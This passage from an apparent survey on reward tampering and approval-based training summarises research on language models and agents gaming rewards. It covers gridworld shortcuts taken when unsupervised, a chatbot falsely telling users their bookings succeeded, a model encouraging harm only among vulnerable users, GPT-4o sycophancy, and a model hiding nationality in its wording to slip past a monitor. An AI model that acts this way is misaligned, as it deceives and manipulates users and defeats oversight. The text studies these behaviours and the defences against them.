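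The prediction is sound only if the user's updates work the same way in the real and the imagined course of events. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. For example, a user who sees the agent break a vase might add a penalty for breakages. If the safe policy is to stand still, the user would have had no broken vase to react to and would not have added the penalty, so the agent could disregard it.

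Both learning methods can require a lot of computation. The algorithms in the paper evaluate every possible policy, and ten moves in four directions allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences. An agent that judges plans by its current function and ignores later changes to it only has to predict the future states under each policy. The counterfactual version must also infer what the user probably intends and simulate a second history under the safe policy, preferably many times, averaging the results. A practical system would have to approximate these calculations, and Everitt and colleagues did not test how well the incentives hold when the algorithms are approximated.

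Learning agents also have a reason to seek information, which usually helps but could lead an agent to interrogate its user. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, so that the agent learns the intended reward but plans as though its learning process will not change. The agent would then have no reason to stop the user from replacing that process if it went wrong.

### What the guarantees assume

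The results for current-RF optimisation depend on assumptions about how the reward function connects to the rest of the world. Everitt and colleagues name three, and direct learning requires similar assumptions about the data the user provides.

The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Suppose a door on the board opens when x = 1 and there are more rocks behind it. An agent that judges plans by its current rock-collecting function, even if that function later changes, now has a reason to edit x. In a less contrived case, an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

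The reward function must also be uninformative, meaning its parameters carry no information about how the world will behave. If the user's reaction to an edit would reveal where to find more rocks, an agent that accounts for later changes to its reward function could gain by making the edit. An agent that ignores later changes doesn't need this assumption, provided it plans as though it will never observe them.

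Finally, the reward function must be state-based, meaning it scores a future state by what is in it, whatever reward function is in force at the time. If the current function instead returned whatever the later function returns, judging plans by it would be the same as judging them by the later function, and the agent would again set both parameters to 1.

Each of these assumptions is a missing arrow in a causal diagram, so a guarantee about one kind of influence depends on other kinds being absent. Everitt and colleagues accept that the assumptions will often not hold fully, and recommend judging case by case how much that matters.

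### Choosing which parent to ask

An agent that learns its reward function while acting on it can influence what it learns without editing anything. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to want and adopts whatever answer it gets. Becoming a banker is worth 10 under the banker reward function, while becoming a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor reward function, because the banker's reward is easier to obtain.

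A learning process, in their sense, is a rule that gives the probability of each reward function after any history of actions and observations. It is riggable if the agent's choice of policy changes the reward function the agent will learn on average, and unriggable otherwise.

An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. The reward function depends on facts about the environment, and the agent's history only provides evidence about them. If R is a reward function, μ a possible environment and h the agent's history, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that

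P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over all possible environments. The child's rule for learning is always the same, but it falls into a different class depending on what the child believes about its parents.

| The child's belief | Expected value of asking the mother | Expected value of asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |
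| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, and each answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |

In the first case the child already knows how each parent would answer, so it chooses its reward function by choosing whom to ask. In the last case what both parents would say is a fact about the world, and the child learns it by asking either one.

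The middle case isn't uninfluenceable, even though either parent is equally likely to say banker or doctor. Consider the world in which the mother would say banker and the father doctor. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", this world is still possible and the banker function is certain, so this world's reward function must be banker. If the child asks the father and hears "doctor", the same argument gives doctor. No single reward function fits this world, and whenever the parents disagree, the result depends on which one the child asks.

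A riggable process can make an agent accept a loss under every reward function it might learn. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 point under both the banker and doctor functions. In the first case, the child still asks her because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 for asking the father. It does this even though asking her is worse under both functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the agent to accept this kind of loss.

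### Losing at chess on purpose

Unriggability rules out such sacrifices, but it still allows serious manipulation. In another example from the same paper, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns 1 point if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the rewards but not the sides. It would then earn its point when its opponent won.

The process is unriggable because the swap doesn't change the average over reward functions. With or without it, the agent has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win and a 50% chance of being rewarded for a black win. But the swap means the agent is rewarded when its own side loses, and losing a game of chess deliberately is much easier than winning one. If the agent wins 60% of the games it tries to win and can lose almost every game it tries to lose, the swap raises its expected reward from 0.6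 to nearly 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse: with a large enough set of possible environments, every unriggable process has the same expected reward function after each complete history as some uninfluenceable one. Only the averages have to match, so the reward function in a particular environment can be one that nobody asked for. For the child who thinks all four combinations are equally likely, their construction gives the world in which both parents say banker a reward function of 1.5 times banker minus 0.5 times doctor, which penalizes becoming a doctor even though neither parent asked for that.

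Their remedy is to define the reward counterfactually, which they explain with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that was written in the envelope an hour ago, that reward is uninfluenceable. If it is told to maximise whatever reward will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. The reward becomes uninfluenceable again if the instruction refers to what would have been written had nobody turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but the note is not evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

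### What the learning agents did

Armstrong and colleagues put the child's problem on a 4 × 3 board and trained agents with Q-learning, repeating each set-up 1,000 times. Money lay one step north of the start and a stethoscope one step south. The father was one step west and the mother two steps east, and each move reduced the reward by 0.1. A standard agent weighted the two reward functions equally until it asked a parent, then adopted the first answer it received. A counterfactual agent used the answer it would have received by going straight to the mother. The table gives the value of the policy each agent converged on.

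| Parents' answers | What the standard agent did | Its own estimate | Its reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asked the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asked the father, then followed his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
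| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asked the father, then followed his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent took four extra moves to get an answer it could already predict, because its reward function changed only when it heard the answer. In the second row, asking would have fixed its reward function as doctor, so it asked nobody and credited itself with half the value of the money, for a total of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9.

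In the third row, the unriggable case, the agent chose the father because he was closer. When the parents agreed, it averaged 5.2. When they disagreed, it pursued the wrong career and lost 0.3 in moving costs. The overall average was (5.2 − 0.3)/2 = 2.45, less than half of what the agent expected.

The researchers defined the mother's answer as correct, and the counterfactual agent always used the mother's answer, so it necessarily had the right reward function. If they had chosen the father's answer instead, the counterfactual agent in the first row would have taken the money and scored −0.1. The experiments show how a process the agent can influence goes wrong, but they can't show that a designer will pick the right counterfactual.

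That choice is hard to revise later. Armstrong and colleagues observe that a learning process which people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". But the user in the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld is useful because the designers did not get everything right in advance, and the user repairs the faulty reward function partway through.

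### Language models in the AI Safety Gridworlds

The public code for *AI Safety Gridworlds* now includes a rocks and diamonds environment, but it was not one of the original nine. In 2026, Çağatan and Zhao ran language models through all nine of those but not rocks and diamonds. Their results therefore don't directly show whether a model would edit its own reward function, but they do show what happens when a model trains on a reward that differs from what the designer wants.

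Each environment has a visible reward and a performance score that the agent never sees. The two differ in five of the nine environments, for different reasons. The tomato task lets the agent alter the reward function's input, and the off-switch task lets it disable an interruption, whereas the boat race copies the misspecified reward of CoastRunners.

In the off-switch task, the model Qwen3-235B-Thinking had an excellent hidden score of 41.27, which would normally suggest that it accepted interruption. But its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an item to collect. It walked onto the square and, when the environment halted it, concluded that it had picked up the item. An agent can score well on a test for one kind of influence without knowing that the influence is possible.

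The Absent Supervisor task tests whether an agent behaves the same when nobody is watching. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, minus 1 per step, and the short route crosses a square with a 30-point penalty. A supervisor is present in half the episodes, at random. The visible reward includes the penalty only in those episodes, but the hidden score always includes it. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden score. The 14.7-point difference corresponds to 49 unsupervised crossings in 100 episodes, so the model crossed in nearly every unsupervised episode. But Çağatan and Zhao found that the models preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was there, so the model was not misbehaving only when unobserved.

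Çağatan and Zhao used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Before training, none of the models did well on either measure. Training changed that for the largest model, which reached about 40 on the visible reward and 25 on the hidden score. An agent that crossed in every episode would lose an average of 15 points to visible penalties, so it could not score above 35 on the visible reward. The model must therefore usually have taken the long route when supervised. The 15-point gap between its two scores is what crossing in every unsupervised episode would produce. The training run had not fully settled, so these figures are provisional.

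In the boat race, the trained models stepped back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. Each arrow is worth 3 points and each move subtracts 1, so a cycle of two moves earns 1 point, or 25 over a 50-step episode. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models ended with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Steady laps would have given a hidden score of about 50.

Çağatan and Zhao tried to correct this behaviour across their tasks by giving finer credit to individual steps, prompting the models to explore, letting them see more of their own history, and rewarding more varied output. None of these worked. They attribute the failures to poor exploration, saying that the models are competent enough to find a rewarding strategy immediately and so never try the safe one.

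That explanation fits only some of the tasks. According to Leike and colleagues, going back and forth in the boat race earns as much visible reward as going round the track. In Absent Supervisor, the short route earns more whenever the supervisor is away. Better exploration helps an agent find the strategies that earn the most visible reward. In these two tasks, that reward would give even an agent that had tried every strategy no reason to prefer the intended one.

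Exploration does matter in the Island Navigation task, where the visible and hidden scores are the same. Models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal. Entering the water ended the penalty for each step, as the pit did in the earlier example. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model found the real goal and scored close to the maximum, but other runs did not.

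Scoring agents on something they can't see could seem unfair, but Leike and colleagues defend it because real reward functions leave things out too. A faulty reward function gives the agent no reason to correct the fault, unlike a changed environment, where an agent that copes badly loses reward and so has a reason to improve. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) also runs agents in five of these gridworlds without mentioning safety objectives or hidden rewards, and leaves them to discover the dangers through experience.

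Çağatan and Zhao tested how much of the problem came from hiding the goal. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without being told, so the instruction closed just over half the gap between the two models.

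## Human approval as a training signal

A designer who trains a system on human approval assumes that approval rises only when the work gets better. Approval also depends on the rater's beliefs, mood and blind spots. The assumption therefore fails if the system's output can change these or take advantage of them. Two paths run from an output to its score:

output → quality of the work → approval

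output → rater's beliefs and mood → approval

Developers can move a scoring script out of an agent's reach, but a person has to see the agent's behaviour to rate it. In a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues represent this with a causal diagram in which the person's preferences lie on a path from behaviour to feedback. The agent can therefore have an incentive to influence those preferences, even in a single exchange.

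The two ways of exploiting a rater need different fixes. Flattery may change the rater by putting them in a better mood. A rater who never tests a program on negative numbers already had that habit, and training favours programs that fail where the rater doesn't look, much as evolution favoured a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby PCs. Better tools or more time can remove a blind spot, as the white lines did for people judging the robot hand, but they won't necessarily protect a rater from flattery.

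### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a chatbot trains on its users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users played by other language models, which gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated less likely, and the next round began with the updated model.

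The conversations came from four settings. In one, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings if it encouraged them. In another, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed with an error the users couldn't see. In the third, users asked for advice on whether to try something harmful for the first time. In the fourth, users with strong opinions asked political questions.

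Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The booking assistant falsely told users that their bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. The therapist encouraged violence and drug use. The researchers had designed the feedback to reward such replies, so the results show how readily a model learns to exploit a rater, but they don't measure how many real users would reward these replies.

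A further experiment on the therapist makes that limitation less reassuring. The researchers made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval, while the other 98% rewarded good advice. The model learned to encourage harm among the 2% and behaved properly with everyone else, using background information about each user to tell the groups apart. It did this even when that information did not describe the gameable users as gullible.

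A simplified calculation shows why training favours this policy. Suppose 2% of users are gameable and give 1 point for encouragement and 0 for good advice, while other users do the reverse. Giving everybody good advice earns an average of 0.98, encouraging everybody earns 0.02, and giving each group what it rewards earns 1. The gain over giving everybody good advice is only 0.02, so a developer watching the average would hardly notice it. Reading a random sample of conversations might not help either. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a sample of 50 contains none of them about 36% of the time.

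Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity also missed the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained therapist model scored no differently from the original model. Williams and colleagues then tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the test scores. Using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, this filtering led the assistant to stop lying about bookings and steer users away from booking instead, which was harder for the filter to recognise.

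### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people took part directly. It used small models that are now old. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the reward-model method that trained the robot hand. The researchers compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

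Thirty-five people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had produced the work. Correctness hardly changed with training, but approval rose in every set-up. The table also gives the judges' overall error rate and how often they approved incorrect work.

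| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong work approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The programming result has a plausible explanation. In a pilot study, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. After training, incorrect programs often passed every test the judges wrote. These programs were also harder to read, so the judges relied more on those tests.

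Many people took these findings as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll give strong reasons to doubt that. They found that the code cut each story to about 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the stories average about 5,000. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right.

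If a model can't find the correct answer and its judge can't recognise one, the model can raise its reward only by being more persuasive. The original set-up came close to this. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with the full stories, a newer model and a prompt that let it reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they put the shortened stories back but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

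Wen and colleagues replied that it is realistic for human evaluators to have limited information, and that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. But those judges had other aids, and the original paper doesn't mention the cuts. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the code cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions, a less severe fault. The human results in the table still show how people judged these models, but they are poor evidence of what RLHF does when the system and its judge both have the information they need.

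### The GPT-4o update

A clearer case came from a production system in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

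The GPT-4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change, together with others involving memory and fresher data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

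Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training. If a model raises its ratings by pleasing people, a trial that counts ratings will make the fault look like an improvement. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. It has since said that this decision was wrong and that it would test for sycophancy before future releases.

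OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. Its account also doesn't establish how far the model changed its users. People who already preferred agreement would have rewarded a flattering model without any change in their mood or opinions. Fuelling a user's anger does change the user, but OpenAI didn't report whether angrier users gave better ratings. (Lasting changes in what people want are more of a concern for recommender systems, which deal with the same person for months.)

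### Models that stand in for raters

People are slow and expensive, so most approval training relies on a model that imitates them. A system in training can't win approval by improving this model's mood, but it can try millions of outputs against the model, which may have blind spots. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Singhal and others, in which a system trained on a reward model built from people's votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange produced longer answers of lower quality. In Wen and colleagues' own task, which involved answering questions about a story, the rerun with the original settings produced models that picked the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The reward still rose, because the judge didn't have the story and so couldn't penalise this.

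Tone can also affect a model's verdict. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality. In one version, a second model, which the training left unchanged, accepted or rejected each applicant based on the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The first model learned to describe applicants more or less favourably depending on their nationality, and the second model's decisions varied with the tone.

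Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a public replication of a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit biases in reward models and conceal this. Auditors can test their methods on this known case, though methods that work there may not work on faults that nobody planted. A technique that reads a model's internal activity had almost perfectly detected bad programs from a model trained to write them. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar technique on their own model's incorrect programs, it did little better than chance.

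An AI assistant that points out errors and attempts at manipulation should make human raters harder to fool. But Ward and colleagues show that the system's behaviour still affects its feedback through the rater, and now through the assistant too. The system can gain by deceiving either one. Removing this incentive requires changing how training uses the rating, as well as how well informed the rater is.

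### Asking about an action the agent did not take

In ordinary approval training, the agent acts and the rater scores that action. If the action also corrupts the rating, it benefits from its own corruption. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, break this link in four steps:

1. The agent draws an action from its policy and carries it out.
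2. It draws a second action, the query, independently from the same policy.
3. The rater scores the query, taking its long-term consequences into account.
4. Training adjusts the probability of the query and ignores the action that the agent carried out.

Suppose an agent can work, which deserves an approval rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. Ordinary approval training gives working 1 and tampering 10, so the agent learns to tamper. If the agent tampers half the time under decoupled approval, half of the ratings for each action are 10 points too high. Ratings for working then average 1 + 5 = 6, and ratings for tampering average 0 + 5 = 5. The average for working stays 1 point higher however often the agent tampers.

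The general proof has the same form. Let δ(k) be the true approval of query k, c the corruption caused by the executed action, and ∇log π(k) the direction that makes k more likely. The expected update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] E[∇log π(k)].

The executed action and the query are independent, so the average of the last term is the product of its two factors' averages. One of those factors, ∇log π(k), always averages to zero, so the corruption drops out on average.

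This works only if the corruption adds the same amount to the rating of every query. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many real cases would violate this condition, such as an action that raises approval only for itself. In the example, suppose tampering adds 10 points only when the query is also about tampering. If the agent tampers with probability p, the average rating is 10p for queries about tampering and 1 for queries about working, so training favours tampering if p is above 0.1 and working if p is below it. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker guarantee might hold if such actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to later work.

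The condition is especially hard to meet for a chatbot. To rate a reply that the chatbot didn't send, a person still has to read it, and a flattering reply can flatter the rater just as it would have flattered the user. Decoupling protects against the executed action's effect on the feedback, but not against a persuasive query.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stored each rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. A neural network trained on the true rewards stood in for the human rater and did not account for tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored rating ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

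| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the executed action, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the executed action, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
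| True reward that the blocks could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The best decoupled agent tampered with the blocks no more often than an agent that had nothing to gain from moving them, which disturbed them by accident in 6% of episodes. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from optimising only the rating of the next action, which all four approval methods do. This gives the agent no reason to go looking for a block, but agents trained without decoupling still threw blocks they came across on the way to the apples.

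The detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time. The same detector had caught all the tampering by a separate agent that tampered in the usual way. Decoupled approval doesn't need to recognise tampering, which is its main advantage over a detector. But raters must judge actions whose consequences they never see, and the experiment did not test whether people can do this accurately. The agents also needed about 100 million steps of training, far more than people could rate.

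### Optimising one step at a time

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a remedy for exploits that take several steps. An ordinary agent chooses its current action partly for the rewards it expects later, so it can learn to spend one step preparing to mislead its evaluator in the next. MONA removes later rewards from the calculation. For each action, training maximises only

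immediate reward + overseer's approval,

where the approval is a forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only through plans whose early steps make sense to the overseer. The overseer has to make the forecast without seeing what the action led to.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control the approval it receives now, including by misleading the overseer about its current action.

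In the first of three experimental settings, a model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote correct but trivial tests, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Models trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

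The second was the loan task, this time with one model rewriting the application and then making the decision from the rewritten text. With ordinary training, the model passed the applicant's nationality to itself through the wording of the rewrite. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The rewrite reported a very low debt-to-income ratio when the application described her as Welsh, but very little disposable income when it described her as English. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality almost never triggered. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its performance.

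In the third, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent could block the camera with a box, push in both boxes and collect the reward twice. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this difference with a neural-network agent and began testing approval signals learned from data instead of written by hand.

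MONA can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see why its early steps are useful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA would find the best policy if the forecasts were perfect, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the forecasts correctly value each action on the assumption that the expert takes over afterwards. With poor forecasts, it can fail at the task. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they considered monitoring and fixing exploits sufficient.

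Approval also has to stay independent of results. When it depended on what a frozen copy of the loan model decided, the rewriting model learned to sway that copy through its tone, as described above. As in decoupled approval, the model being trained didn't carry out the later steps, but it could still influence the outcome that determined its approval. An overly insightful forecaster can cause the same problem. If the overseer consults a prediction market, traders may notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer will then approve the rewrite without knowing why it works.

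MONA does not prevent exploits that fit into one step, and Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. They argue that such exploits are usually easier to detect, and that designers can make the steps small enough to evaluate. This is reasonable for an agent that writes tests or moves boxes, but it helps much less with a chatbot, where one reply can be the whole exploit. Williams and colleagues' therapist and political conversations lasted a single exchange, so training on them was already short-sighted in MONA's sense, and the models still learned to exploit their users.

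## Users' preferences and future data in recommender and prediction systems

A recommender system chooses the films, posts or videos a person sees, and over months its choices can change what that person likes. Its designers usually treat users' tastes as fixed and build the system to learn them. They also assume that future data will come from the same distribution as past data, whatever the system recommends.

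The second assumption comes from supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict answers from past examples. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) explains that this method treats the distribution of data as fixed and unaffected by the model's predictions. Under this assumption, a model's error on past data is a fair guide to its error on future data. But if a system's outputs change people, the system can improve its score either by predicting them better or by making them easier to predict.

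### Predictions that change their own data

A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions that influence their own targets performative. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that D is the same for every θ. Without that assumption, there are two ways to define the best model:

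- A stable model has the lowest average error of any model on the data that its own use produces. Retraining on those data gives the same model back.
- An optimal model has the lowest average error when each candidate faces the data that it would itself produce.

Their example is a biased coin with a visible feature X, which is either 1 or −1. The model predicts that the chance of heads is 1/2 + θX. The true chance is

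1/2 + μX + εθX,

where μ is the effect of the feature and ε is the influence of the prediction. Let μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.3, and consider a coin with X = 1. Before anyone uses a model, it lands heads 70% of the time. A model trained on those flips has θ = 0.2 and predicts 70%, but using the model raises the true chance to 76%. Retraining gives θ = 0.26, then 0.278, then 0.283, and eventually settles at

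μ/(1 − ε) = 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29.

A learner that counts its own influence instead minimises the average squared error with every effect of θ included:

1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

The minimum is at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

| Model | Predicted chance of heads | True chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable (θ ≈ 0.29) | 78.6% | 78.6% | 0.168 |
| Optimal (θ = 0.5) | 100% | 85% | 0.150 |

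The optimal model predicts heads with certainty and is wrong 15% of the time, so as a forecast it is badly calibrated. It still has the lower error because its extreme prediction makes the coin more predictable. (These values lie exactly at the edge of the range that Perdomo and colleagues allow, which requires ε to be below 1/2 − μ. At ε = 0.29 the optimal model predicts about 98%, and the pattern is the same.)

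Retraining uses only the direct effect of θ on the error, with the data held fixed. The optimal learner's gradient also includes θ's indirect effect, through the data, which is the term that a false exogeneity assumption leaves out. The stable model also changes the coin, from 70% heads to 78.6%, but training never favours a value of θ because of that change.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. A follow-up, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), warns that a stable model can still have a very high error on the data it produces, and recommends minimising that error directly. This suits a forecaster who only wants a low error, but when the data describe people,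 it also rewards the model for making them more predictable.

Influence can also be the purpose of a prediction. A system that warns drivers of a collision works best when its predictions turn out false. In the 1950s, economists studied forecasts that affect their own outcomes, as *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) recounts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) covers both self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions. The mathematics is the same whether or not the influence is welcome, so the designer has to decide which kinds of influence the system may use.

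### How a training method can hide an incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs. It distinguishes between an incentive that exists and one that a learner can act on. A recommender might score better if it changed its users, but if its training never takes the delayed benefit into account, it will behave as though the incentive didn't exist. The incentive is then hidden, and a change in the training method can reveal it even if the objective stays the same.

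One of their test environments adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or defect, so that an agent plays against its own previous move. The table gives the agent's reward at each step.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next reward by 1. Always cooperating therefore gives an average reward of 0, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. The agent's objective is to maximise only its current reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect. Cooperating represents the unwanted behaviour of giving up reward now to create an easier situation later, as a recommender might by cultivating predictable users.

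Agents trained by a standard method defected as intended. They often cooperated once the researchers added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes the agents' training settings. Each agent still learned only from its current reward, but agents that happened to cooperate scored higher when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them. Larger populations and shorter intervals made cooperation more common.

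Cooperation spread even when the outer loop compared agents after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because an agent cooperating now probably also cooperated one step earlier, so it is already receiving the benefit. The same correlation can affect a learner without an outer loop. In three of five runs, a version of Q-learning that counted only current reward cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its previous move, it was mostly comparing steady defection, with a reward of −0.5, to steady cooperation, with a reward of 0.

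A second test used a model that only made predictions. It had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so its best guess was zero for both. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them removed the randomness from the other at the next step. Models trained with the outer loop often learned to make this less accurate guess.

The proposed fix is to move the learners between copies of the environment at every step. An agent that gives up reward to improve its environment then leaves the benefit to the next agent, so the sacrifice no longer gives it an advantage when the outer loop compares agents. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level without an outer loop, except in some runs with small populations and short intervals, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

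Swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommender. Readers in the simulation became more interested in any topic the system showed them, and those who liked its choices used it more often. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader typically made up the whole audience. Population-based training improved accuracy sooner but also made readers' interests drift faster and further. At accuracies above 60%, it caused more drift than ordinary training at the same accuracy, so better prediction alone doesn't explain the extra drift.

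These results show that the training method affects how far a system exploits drift in its readers, but they can't establish that real readers drift this way, because Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation. Companies may have outer loops of their own. If a platform tries several recommenders on live users and keeps the one with the most engagement, it selects for anything that raised engagement during the trial. That could include changes in the users, even if every version was trained only to get the next click.

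### Whose preferences should count

If a system can change what a user wants, its designers must decide which of the user's preferences it should satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model of reinforcement learning to cover such systems. In its model, a person has a cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each value of θ has its own reward function. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world outside the person.

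In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first exposure is worth −100 to him and converts him, after which each exposure is worth 100. If the system sums the reward Bob gets at each step, the net gain from influencing him is zero after two steps and positive from the third. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise total clicks have roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

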